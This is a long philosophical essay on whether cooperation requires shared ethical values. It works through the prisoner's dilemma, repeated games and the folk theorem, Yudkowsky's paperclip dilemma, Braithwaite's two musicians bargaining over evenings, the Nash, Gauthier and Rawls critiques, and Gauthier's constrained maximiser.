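# Do agents need shared ethical values to cooperate?

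## The two positions and the games used to test them

Game theorists and moral philosophers use "cooperation" to mean joint action that leaves every party better off, by its own standards, than it would be acting alone. Game theory studies situations where the result of one agent's action depends on what other agents do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in 1944. Ten years later, Richard Braithwaite applied it to a problem of fair division in a lecture at Cambridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes him as the first professional philosopher to use it formally in ethics. Philosophers, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have since used it to study what agents must have in common to cooperate.

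One position, value agreement, is that agents must rank outcomes by the same ethical standard to cooperate. The rival position is that each agent needs only a conditional strategy, a plan that depends on what the other agent has done or seems likely to do.

The case for shared values looks strongest when both parties want exactly the same world. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan 1980) quotes and then criticises the philosopher J. L. Mackie on this point. Mackie imagined two people who both aim at the greatest total good, understand the situation and know each other to be rational. He wrote that they are "on the same side" and will act as if they had planned together, even when they choose separately. Such people would gain nothing by cheating each other, so they would not need to monitor each other, keep records of past conduct or punish cheating. Nor would they need to worry about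 the end of the relationship, when a good reputation is no longer useful.

Defenders of the conditional view think this asks far too much, because agents seldom share an ethical standard and can hardly verify that others hold the standards they profess. Conduct is easier to check. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod compared fixed strategies in repeated games and found that a successful strategy should be "nice", cooperating at first with anyone, and "provocable", ceasing to cooperate for a while with anyone who exploits it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a similar account of social norms, which are rules of acceptable behaviour in a group, backed by sanctions against those who break them. On her account, a person complies with a norm when she expects enough others to comply and believes that enough others expect people to comply, even if she thinks the norm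 is silly.

### Values, rules and ways to settle disputes

Much of the argument between the two camps fails to distinguish three things people can agree on. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps separate them. Claudia and Laura find one bottle of wine. Each can claim it or leave it to the other, and if both claim it, they fight and neither drinks.

Suppose both believe that the bottle should go to whoever would enjoy it more. They agree on values, but they may still fight over the bottle, since each may sincerely think she would enjoy it more.

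Suppose instead that each claims a bottle found at her own house and leaves a bottle found at the other's. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed how a primitive notion of property like this can evolve and keep two people from both claiming the same thing. Claudia and Laura can agree on this rule of conduct without sharing an ethical standard. Claudia might follow it because she believes in property rights, and Laura because she dislikes fighting.

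Or they might have no rule about wine, and toss a coin or ask a neighbour to decide. In that case they accept a way to settle disputes, and they can still disagree afterwards about who deserved the bottle.

A peaceful society is therefore good evidence that its members keep common rules, but rather weak evidence that they share an ethical standard. The claim at issue here is the stronger one, that agents need to agree on values.

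### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses), and the payoffs are numbers that show how good each outcome is for each player. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

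| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So Row defects, and by the same reasoning Column does too. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither party gains by changing its own alone. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal, meaning that another outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

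The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument holds for any goals, although people often take the game to be about selfishness. Even a group of people who rationally pursue noble ends can end up in mutual defection.

*Repeated Games*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows what changes when players meet again, using the example of two construction firms that bid for city contracts. Bidding high counts as cooperating and undercutting as defecting, with the payoffs in the table. After each contract, the city announces another with probability d. d can also stand for a firm's patience, meaning the weight it puts on a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff today. Game theorists call d the discount factor.

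Let Firm B cooperate until Firm A defects, and defect for ever after. Firm A can then expect one of two streams of payoffs:

- by always cooperating: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)
- by defecting from the start: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Cooperating is at least as good as long as 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiply both sides by (1 − d) and this becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, which gives

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

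The numerator is what a firm gains in the round when it first cheats. The denominator is how far its payoff falls once the punishment starts. With d at 1/4, a firm that always undercuts averages 4 a round against such an opponent, which beats the 3 it would get from cooperating. With d at 3/4, it averages only 2. The condition is fairly easy to meet, because a game that continues with probability 0.5 lasts only two rounds on average. A larger gain from cheating raises the threshold. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use 10 instead of 5 in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, which raises it to 7/9, or an average of four and a half rounds.

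Neither firm has to care about the other for this to work. But two firms that always undercut each other are also in equilibrium, however patient they are, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The firms must also be uncertain about which contract will be the last. If both know, both will undercut on it, so neither has anything to lose by undercutting on the one before, and so on back to the first. John Nash, who gave the equilibrium concept its general form, drew this distinction between finite and indefinite repetition in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, in which the colleagues had played exactly a hundred rounds.

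The idea extends to strangers. The economist Robert Sugden described a rule for a whole community in which people cooperate with innocent partners and defect against guilty ones, meaning those who have cheated an innocent partner. If enough people follow the rule, a cheat loses the cooperation of every future partner as well as the present one. But everyone must be able to tell the guilty from the innocent, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this gets less likely as the community grows.

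### The folk theorem

The firms are one instance of a family of results that game theorists call the folk theorem. According to the theorem, if a game can produce a pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than they get in the equilibrium of a single round, and the players are patient enough, then some equilibrium of the repeated game yields exactly that pair. James Friedman published the founding result in 1971. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended it to a wider range of payoffs in 1986 by using harsher punishments.

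This result supports the conditional view but also poses its biggest problem, because "any pair" includes some very unequal ones. Suppose Column always cooperates while Row defects in every second round. Row averages about 4 and Column about 1.5. Row is exploiting Column, but Column would get only 1 from permanent mutual defection, so if Row threatens that, Column does best to keep cooperating. A calculation like the one above for the firms shows that this unequal arrangement is a stable equilibrium once d reaches about 0.84.

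The theorem also depends on conditions that real agents may not meet. Jackson and colleagues say that agents must observe others' behavior quickly enough and give enough weight to the future. *Supergames*, an economics text, adds that players must know their own payoffs and their rivals', but acknowledges that this is unlikely in practice. This last condition makes values relevant again, because each party needs to know roughly what the other's aims are, even if it doesn't share them.

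### Cooperation without shared values

A thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, shows how little the parties can have in common. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, he objects that the prisoners' story asks readers to pretend to be selfish, which most people cannot really do. They feel for the accomplice, so their preferences don't match the payoffs in the table, and he wanted a case where defecting would seem *right*.

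In one game, four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. Humanity can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximizer, an agent from another dimension that feels neither pleasure nor pain. Its only goal is to increase the number of paperclips in its own universe, and it can make them from the same substance. Each side has one chance to take an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the stock.

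| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The two sides share no ethical standard for comparing their payoffs. The humans would give up any number of paperclips for one life, and the maximizer does not value lives. Both sides still prefer the top left cell to the bottom right, so mutual gain is possible without agreement about what is worth gaining.

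Yudkowsky stipulates that the two sides have never met before and never will again, so the usual argument leads both to defect rather than reach the top left cell. But if they met repeatedly, and the humans valued every life equally and the paperclip maximizer valued every paperclip equally, the formula from the construction firms would apply unchanged and give 0.5 again, since (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. A human and a paperclip maximizer with reason to expect further dealings could keep a bargain as stable as that of two builders, so cooperation does not always require shared values.

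The one-off meeting still favors the other side. One reader of the post found that the dilemma disappears when both players give equal weight to both payoffs. In the standard table, if Row and Column each care about the total, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each of them, a single defection 5, and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. Shared values of this kind produce cooperation in a single meeting, without any threat.

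### Shared values without cooperation

Regan thought this does not always work. His counterexample has two agents, Whiff and Poof, and two buttons. Both agents are act-utilitarians, so each holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. Neither can influence the other's choice. Each cell has only one number because it gives the value of the whole resulting world.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
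|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Whether both push or neither does, each has done the best thing available given what the other did. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff would turn 6 into 0 by pushing. So both can fully satisfy their shared moral theory and still end up with 6 when they could have had 10. Regan thought such cases were common in real life, and mentioned taxpaying, voting and saving resources in a shortage.

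Mackie said of a similar example that two rational people of goodwill would head for the peak. Regan agrees that they obviously should, but replies that act-utilitarianism doesn't explain why, because both outcomes satisfy it as long as each agent has responded correctly to the other. Whiff needs a belief about what Poof will do. If he goes by expected value, he should push only when he thinks the chance that Poof will push is at least 6 in 16, and he can't work out that chance from their agreement about the value of every cell in the table.

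Common sense supports Mackie in this table, since one cell is clearly best. In Regan's next example, no single cell is best. Both pushing is worth 3, exactly one pushing 4, and neither pushing 0. The best result requires two agents in identical positions, with identical values, to do different things, and their values don't determine who should do which. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* concludes more generally that without some knowledge of how others are likely to act, the principle of utility alone gives an agent no useful guidance.

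Regan, a careful defender of a shared moral standard, found that he had to include a conditional strategy in it. Under his co-operative utilitarianism, each agent first works out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves.

### Coordination, bargaining and pure conflict

Whiff and Poof face a coordination problem because they rank the outcomes alike and their only difficulty is matching their choices. Communication would normally solve it. Coordination is harder when the parties want to match but disagree about which option to choose. *Cooperative Agents*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course on AI systems that interact with one another, uses a classic example in which two friends want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather hear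 the other's favorite together than go alone.

| | Stravinsky fan picks Bach | Stravinsky fan picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach fan picks Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach fan picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This is a bargaining problem, a situation with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the parties rank differently. Each friend has a reason to match the other and a reason to hold out. If they fail to agree, both get 0, and this outcome is called the disagreement point.

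In a game of pure conflict, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, one player hides in one of two places and the other searches one of them.

| | Hider goes left | Hider goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker looks left | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Seeker looks right | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This game also has an equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with equal odds and get 0 on average. But they have nothing to gain by cooperating. The payoffs in every cell sum to zero, so no outcome is better for both players than any other. Repeating the game doesn't help, because no pair of average payoffs gives both players more than 0. The folk theorem therefore gives no equilibrium that is better for both, and conditional strategies are useless. Only a change in what the players want or can do would turn this into a different game.

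### Does the conditional view define conflict away?

Critics charge that the conditional view gets its results by leaving real conflict out of the picture. Nobody seems to have made the whole charge in one place. It breaks up into four claims, which different people have made for different reasons, some of them as plain descriptions and not as complaints at all:

1. The conditional view takes each party's aims as given.
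2. It studies only cases in which every party can gain.
3. The moral dispute returns as soon as the parties must choose among equilibria.
4. Power sets the terms, and some parties drop out altogether.

The philosopher Max Khan Hayward is the closest critic on aims. In *Doing Our Best* (2023), he argues that moral guidance cannot consist in reacting to the world as one finds it, because what other people do depends partly on what they think they ought to do. He is arguing against act-utilitarianism, but the argument applies to anyone who takes the likely behaviour of others as given when deciding what to do.

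A cruder version appears in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. The economist Robin Hanson wrote there that the entries in a payoff table are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. Another commenter replied that economists are "defining away empathy" in how they present the problem. Hanson is right about the theory, which doesn't require players to be selfish. But Hayward's point still holds, because a payoff table has no move for changing someone's mind, and changing a mind can achieve a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who exchange promises, one of whom must act first. If the second would feel more guilt about breaking her word than she would gain from it, she will keep it. The first, knowing this, can safely go ahead even if she has no such conscience herself. They can cooperate without repeated dealings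 or outside punishment.

The claim about mutual gain follows from definitions given by the conditional view's own supporters. In David Gauthier's theory of morality, which is based on rational bargaining, a cooperative agent does her part in a joint plan only if she expects the others to do theirs and would benefit if everyone did. The folk theorem covers only payoffs that are better for both players than mutual defection. Both definitions therefore exclude pure conflict.

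The usual defence is empirical. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, held that parties in conflict rarely have completely opposed interests. Even enemies with missiles both want to avoid a nuclear war. This reply is good but incomplete, because what counts as a gain depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without an agreement. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested the Spanish conquest of Mesoamerica as a real example of the paperclip game. It may better illustrate a case the game leaves out, in which a conqueror who expects to win outright has little to gain from any agreement, however much the other side would give for one.

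The folk theorem makes the claim about choosing among equilibria hard to reject, because when many arrangements are stable, stability cannot be the reason to prefer one of them. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson showed that a group with enough members willing to punish can stabilise almost any norm, good or bad. Bargaining theorists have proposed several formulas for picking one outcome, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that none is clearly best and that anyone who picks one also accepts a set of normative judgements. Disagreement over the principle for choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone is called normative disagreement.

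One answer to this doesn't depend on principles. Skyrms modelled a population whose members meet in pairs and claim a third, a half or two thirds of some good, getting nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Strategies that earn more become more common. From most starting mixes, the population ends up with everyone claiming half, though nobody in the model has any idea of fairness. When agents were somewhat more likely to meet others with the same strategy, every run plotted in the encyclopedia ended there. But the claimants in the model are interchangeable, so the result is much less reassuring where one side is stronger.

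The last claim is about strength, and the concert game shows one way it works. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a strategic player who prefers Stravinsky and faces an opponent that learns by trial and reward. The strategic player always chooses Stravinsky, so the opponent never gets a reward for choosing Bach and learns to settle for a reward of 1. Similarly, a party that loses less when talks fail can press for more, which game theorists call a threat advantage.

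David Hume described the parties who are left out in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to make their resentment felt. He thought people would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently but not, strictly speaking, by justice. Hume presented this as a consequence of his own account, which bases justice on mutual usefulness. Because the creatures can neither trade with the strong nor threaten them, their only protection is that the strong happen to hold a value that covers them.

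## Two musicians bargaining over shared evenings

Braithwaite's Cambridge lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), shows how a threat advantage works in a case small enough to calculate in full. It tries to arbitrate between two neighbours, a classical pianist called Luke and a jazz trumpeter called Matthew, who live in a house where anything louder than conversation carries through the walls. According to a review in The Spectator, *The Calculus of Happiness* (1955), each man has one free hour a day, the same hour for both. (The review mistakenly swaps their instruments.) The two men need to decide who plays on which evenings.

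### What Luke and Matthew want

Each man most wants to play alone, and his second choice is to listen to the other. Luke would rather have silence than both of them playing at once, and Matthew has the opposite preference.

These rankings don't show how strongly each man feels, which an arbitrator has to know to say how many evenings each should get. Patrick Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains that Braithwaite measured strength of preference with gambles, a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. Luke's best outcome, playing alone, has the value 1, and his worst, both men playing at once, has the value 0. If he would be equally happy with an evening of Matthew's trumpet and a coin toss between those two outcomes, the trumpet is worth 1/2 to him. The same method gives Matthew a scale of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia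 of Philosophy lists the payoffs, with Luke's first.

| | Matthew silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke silent | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| Luke plays | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

If Luke is playing, Matthew gets 2/9 by listening and only 1/9 by joining in. If Matthew is playing, Luke gets 1/2 by listening and nothing by joining in. So once they have a timetable, each man has a reason to follow it every evening, even if nobody punishes violations and the two disagree about music and ethics.

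So far this is a good case for the conditional view. But Luke and Matthew would have no trouble keeping to any timetable that gives each evening to one of them, including one on which Matthew plays every night. All these timetables are also Pareto-optimal, since moving an evening from one man to the other always makes one of them worse off. The men's difficulty is therefore in agreeing on which timetable to use.

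### Braithwaite's solution

Braithwaite built on an arbitration scheme that Howard Raiffa had published in 1953. Raiffa's scheme needed a way to compare one person's payoffs with another's, and Braithwaite's main addition was a rate for converting between them.

Braithwaite started from what each man can guarantee himself. Luke's cautious strategy is to play on a quarter of the evenings, chosen at random, which guarantees him an average of 3/8 whatever Matthew does. Matthew's is to play on a fifth of them, which guarantees him 1/5. Each man also has an aggressive strategy that holds the other to his guaranteed minimum. Luke's is to play nine evenings in ten, and Matthew's is to play five in eight. Braithwaite assumed that the men benefit equally from switching from the cautious strategy to the aggressive one while the other stays cautious. The switch is worth about 0.368 to Luke on his scale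 and 0.307 to Matthew on his. If those amounts are equal, one unit on Matthew's scale is worth 6/5 of a unit on Luke's.

Next, suppose that each man gives up on agreement and tries only to come out ahead of the other. Luke then wants to maximise his own payoff minus 6/5 of Matthew's, and Matthew wants to minimise that difference.

| Luke's advantage | Matthew silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
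| Luke silent | 1/6 | −7/10 |
| Luke plays | 11/15 | −2/15 |

Luke increases his advantage by playing, and Matthew reduces it by playing, whatever the other does. So both play, and at this disagreement point Luke gets 0 and Matthew gets 1/9.

The arbitrator then improves on the disagreement point as much as possible while keeping the gap between the two men the same, so both must gain equally in the common unit. Let s be the fraction of evenings on which Luke plays. His average payoff is s + (1 − s)/2, or (1 + s)/2, and all of it is gain because he started from 0. Matthew's average payoff is 1 − 7s/9, which is (8 − 7s)/9 more than the 1/9 he started from. Equal gains require

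(1 + s)/2 = 6/5 × (8 − 7s)/9

and so s = 17/43. Over 43 evenings, Luke plays on 17 and Matthew on 26.

The payoffs fit a split of 26 evenings for Matthew and 17 for Luke, though accounts of the lecture often give 27 and 16. The two gains are supposed to be equal, and with 17 evenings for Luke, both musicians gain 0.698 in the common unit. With 16, Luke would gain 0.686 and Matthew 0.719. The American philosopher John Rawls also gives 26 and 17 in *Justice as Fairness* (1958).

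The weakest step is the exchange rate between the two men's preferences, which Braithwaite defended mostly with the geometry of a parabola that the four outcomes determine. Suppes admired the lecture but doubted that geometry would do much to persuade the two men, and he thought that any "natural" unit of preference needed to rest on simpler principles.

### Why Matthew gets more evenings

Matthew gets the extra evenings because he minds the noise less, not because he enjoys playing more. When both play, each could do better by stopping but keeps playing to put pressure on the other. Luke would gain 1/2 per evening by stopping, while Matthew would gain only 1/9, or 2/15 in Luke's units. The noise is Luke's worst outcome, but Matthew prefers it to silence.

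A variation on the case shows how much depends on this. Keep every payoff and the exchange rate as they are, but suppose that the landlord bans all music until the two men agree. The disagreement point is now silence, which is worth 1/6 to Luke and 0 to Matthew. Equal gains now require

(1 + s)/2 − 1/6 = 6/5 × (1 − 7s/9)

which gives s = 26/43. The shares have swapped exactly, with 26 evenings for Luke and 17 for Matthew, though neither man's feelings about music have changed at all.

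### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash published the best-known rule for such problems in 1950. Under this rule, the solution, called the Nash bargaining solution, is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

In a simpler example, two parties can divide 100 units of money if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. If the first gets x, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50. If the first party can secure 20 without a deal, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. At 50 the product is 30 × 50 = 1,500, at 60 it is 40 × 40 = 1,600, and at 70 it is 1,500 again. The first party keeps its 20, and the two share the remaining 80 equally.

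The source of a party's strong position does not affect the result. Suppose the first party has nothing to fall back on but can make the second lose 20 if the talks fail. The product is then x(100 − x + 20), which is largest when x is 60, as before. A party with savings therefore gets the same share as a party with a credible threat to do damage, although many people would call the first division reasonable and the second extortion.

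Nash's rule gives Luke far fewer evenings than Braithwaite's does. The product of the two musicians' gains, (1 + s)/2 for Luke and (8 − 7s)/9 for Matthew, is largest at s = 1/14, so Luke would play on only three evenings in six weeks. He gets so few because he quite likes the trumpet. Even if Matthew played every night, Luke would be 1/2 better off than with both playing, and Matthew loses more on his scale from each evening he gives up than Luke gains on his. A third rule, which David Gauthier favoured, gives each party the same proportion of the most it could have gained.

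| Rule | Luke's share of evenings |
|---|---|
| Nash: largest product of gains | 1/14, about 7% |
| Gauthier: equal proportions of the largest possible gain | 4/11, about 36% |
| Braithwaite: equal gains in a common unit | 17/43, about 40% |

All three rules favour Matthew, but Luke gets more than five times as many evenings under Braithwaite's rule as under Nash's. Each rule has a reasonable defence. Nash's gives the same answer whatever units each party uses, so it doesn't need an exchange rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most widely used. But it can leave a party with less after new options appear, even if all of them are better for that party. Braithwaite's rule avoids this, but it only works if everyone accepts his common unit. Each rule is a kind of welfare function, a way of scoring outcomes for all parties together. Two neighbours who both wanted to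 be fair could still disagree about which one to use.

### Rawls's complaint

Rawls replied to Braithwaite in a long footnote. He changed the instruments so that Matthew is a jazz drummer and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas, and assumed that Matthew doesn't care whether Luke plays. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes. This follows because, if Luke's violin doesn't bother Matthew, Matthew already has his best possible outcome when both play. He has nothing to gain from an agreement, so there is no gain of his to weigh against Luke's, and Luke gets no evenings to himself.

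Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He thought an arbitrator goes wrong at the start by beginning with a particular dispute and taking everyone's preferences and position as given, because this lets in advantages that a fair judge should ignore. He held this view for the rest of his career, writing in his late book *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*).

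Rawls's alternative also begins with self-interested people, but they agree on principles for judging complaints before anyone makes one. Those principles will bind them in future circumstances that they can't foresee, so Matthew would have to consider that he might one day live next to a drummer. Rawls compares this to designing a practice in which an enemy will decide one's place. He thought such people could accept two principles. The first gives everyone an equal right to the greatest liberty that everyone can have, and the second bans inequalities unless they work to everyone's advantage. These principles seem to give each musician half the evenings, since Luke gains nothing from a timetable that gives Matthew more.

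This puts Rawls only partly on the side of value agreement. His parties share a standard for judging claims against one another, but they don't rank all outcomes by the same standard, so Luke can go on thinking that jazz is a waste of an evening. They agree on more than a timetable but don't need a common ethics. Rawls says that a community of saints who all worked for one religious end would hardly have disputes about justice. He thinks the question of justice comes up because people have different ends and press their claims.

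Luke and Matthew can obviously cooperate without Rawls's principles, since the 26–17 timetable is stable, and Rawls doesn't say otherwise. His claim is about what living under the timetable would be like. Luke would know that he had fewer evenings because he was easier to hurt, and Rawls thought that people in this position see their relations as resting partly on force. He later made a related objection to truces between religions.

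### Mutual advantage and impartiality

The political theorist Brian Barry opens *Theories of Justice* with a chapter on the musicians, the "noxious neighbors", and uses them to separate two ideas of justice. Justice as mutual advantage defines just rules as the limits on self-interest that leave everyone better off than having no limits. The parties' strength matters here because it determines how well each would do without rules. Justice as impartiality defines just rules as those that people could defend to one another without relying on who is stronger. Barry's later book *Justice as Impartiality* adds a third model, justice as reciprocity, and *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable* reports that he preferred impartiality to both of the others.

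Braithwaite's solution is a mixture of these. It is impartial in dividing the gains from agreement equally, but it measures those gains from a point the two men reach by trying to get the better of each other. Barry also objected that all the standard solutions share out satisfaction when they should share out opportunity. An arbitrator who shared out opportunity wouldn't need to ask how much Luke hates the noise, and Luke couldn't lose evenings because he dislikes it.

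Supporters of mutual advantage can reply that strong parties won't accept terms that ignore their strength. Wage deals and treaties reflect bargaining power, and people seldom reject them for that reason alone. This is a serious point, but it doesn't justify the 26–17 split. Matthew would average 11/18 with half the evenings, and 2/9 even if Luke had every evening, compared with 1/9 if both played every night. He can threaten to reject an equal division, but he would be much worse off if he did, so he has reason to cooperate without the extra evenings.

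The reply works better in the money example. If one party can get 60 without a deal, it will reject an equal split of 100, however impartial. Nash's rule would give it 80. The weaker party must then choose between unequal terms and no agreement.

### Advice, prediction and fairness

A game theorist could answer Rawls by no longer calling the result of the bargaining fair. The theorist could still use a theory of bargaining to predict what people with certain powers will agree to, or to advise them on what to hold out for, without approving of the result. Rawls accepts this, saying he has no objection to game theory as mathematics or as an account of how amoral egoists might behave, and he admits that people sometimes do behave that way.

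Braithwaite can't easily use this defence, because he claimed more. The Spectator describes his problem as finding the most satisfaction compatible with fair distribution. Suppes says that Braithwaite was reconstructing the concept of fair play for disputes between two people. Lucas (1959), in *Moralists and Gamesmen*, describes the target as "sensible-prudent-and-fair", and says that Braithwaite wanted to work out exactly how much a fair share is. All three read the lecture as a claim about fairness, and Suppes strongly supported it.

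Braithwaite could drop the claim that his solution is fair and offer it as a prediction or as advice. As a prediction it looks doubtful, since it assumes that the neighbours will accept his exchange rate, and Nash's rule gives a very different prediction from the same payoffs. As advice, part of it is excellent. Exactly one of the men should play each evening, and they can each see this without any shared idea of fairness. But any division of the evenings between them fits that advice equally well. To justify 26 and 17, an arbitrator has to explain why the gains should be equal and why they should be measured from the outcome in which both men play at once. That the gains should be equal is a moral claim, and the choice of baseline needs a moral defence if the result is supposed to be fair. So Rawls's objection rules out calling the solution fair, but not calling it sensible or prudent.

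### The king who won't sign

Rawls's drummer has nothing to gain from an agreement with one neighbour. In Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a ruler who has nothing to gain from an agreement with a whole society. According to contract theories of morality, even selfish people would agree to stop harming one another, because each gains more from safety than he loses by giving up the chance to harm. A king can reply that he oppresses many people and almost nobody can oppress him. Rawls's later theory meets this objection by having people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Alexander objects that no such veil exists in real life, and that a real king knows he is king.

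In Nash's formula, the king is a party that can take the whole 100 without a deal. As a party's fallback rises from 20 to 60 to 100, its share rises from 60 to 80 to 100, where the parties have nothing left to bargain over.

Alexander then imagines a hundred men, numbered by strength, who meet in random pairs. The stronger can always oppress the weaker at no risk to himself, and a god enforces any agreement they sign. Someone proposes banning acts that hurt the victim as much as they help the oppressor. Mr. 25 is the victim in about three quarters of his meetings, so he should want the ban, and so should everyone else in the weaker half. The stronger half should refuse. Mr. 99 might accept a narrower ban on acts that hurt the victim at least a hundred times as much as they help the oppressor. Without it, in a hundred meetings he would gain 99 units from such acts and lose 100 in his one meeting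 with Mr. 100. Mr. 100 is never the victim, so he has no reason to sign any ban.

His refusal makes the other agreements collapse. Mr. 99 wanted protection only from Mr. 100, so he refuses too, which leaves Mr. 98 with nobody to gain protection from. In any group of signatories, the strongest member gives something up and gets nothing back, because none of the others could have hurt him. So he leaves, someone else becomes the strongest, and this continues down to Mr. 2. The god's enforcement doesn't help, because it only makes people keep agreements they have signed. Alexander calls this a stupid result and compares it to the way cooperation collapses in a repeated game when both players know which round is the last.

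Alexander suggests some solutions that give the strong something to fear. In one, fights are uncertain, and each man's chance of winning is his share of the two men's combined strength. Mr. 100 would then lose about three in ten fights against random opponents, so he would want a ban on any oppression that harms its victims more than about two and a quarter times as much as it benefits the oppressor. In another, the weak form coalitions. Alexander thinks that real kings behave as well as they do partly because their subjects might overthrow them, and that some governments introduced welfare systems to make revolt less attractive. But the strong can form coalitions too, and he admits that he can't calculate who would gain overall.

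Rawls's early paper doesn't solve this problem either. It assumes that the parties are equal enough in power that none can normally dominate the others, but the king can dominate his subjects. They could still appeal to his conscience, and a king who cared about them might sign a contract that gained him nothing. If he doesn't care, they have to make sure that refusing would leave him worse off.

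## Gauthier's conditional cooperator

Alexander's hundred men have a god who enforces whatever they sign. Without that god, each man also needs a reason to keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it.

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the case for breaking a covenant to a character he called the Foole. The Foole admits that people make covenants, that they sometimes break them and that this is called injustice. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, if it serves a man's own good. Hobbes replied that other people will accept a man who reasons like this only if they misjudge him, and that he can't count on their making that mistake. Hobbes didn't think this argument would be enough to keep the peace, so he also wanted a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke a covenant.

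In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on a sovereign. His agents share no morality and take no interest in one another's welfare. He still wanted every duty to be "truly endorsed in each individual's reason", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* quotes from his first page. If he succeeded, agents can cooperate without shared values, even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

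The philosopher Jean Hampton argued, in a criticism of Hobbes, that whatever kept people from cooperating before they made a contract will probably keep them from honouring it afterwards. If the cause was greed and fear, the parties are still greedy and afraid, and if it was the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, that reasoning applies just as well to a signed contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* applies her criticism to Gauthier as well.

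### What a constrained maximiser does

Gauthier began by asking what kind of agent it is advantageous to be. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever has the highest expected payoff for him, so he keeps an agreement only when he expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. A constrained maximiser is ready to do her part in a joint plan if the plan is roughly fair and leaves her no worse off than if everyone acted alone. She actually does her part when she expects to get more by cooperating than she would if nobody cooperated.

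Mintoff (1993) points out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that the conditional cooperator compares what she expects from cooperating with what she would get if nobody cooperated, not with what she could get by cheating. Suppose that exploiting a partner is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and being exploited 0. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability x, she expects 2x/3 from cooperating. She cooperates when x is above 1/2, because 2x/3 is then more than the 1/3 from mutual defection. A straightforward maximiser compares 2x/3 with what he would expect from defecting against the same partner, which is x + (1 − x)/3. Defecting is better for every x, so he never cooperates.

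A constrained maximiser therefore cooperates even when she is certain that her partner has already done so and that nobody would find out if she cheated. She gives up 1/3 by cooperating. The construction firms that bid for city contracts were straightforward maximisers. They made no such sacrifice, because cheating would have lost them more in later rounds than it gained.

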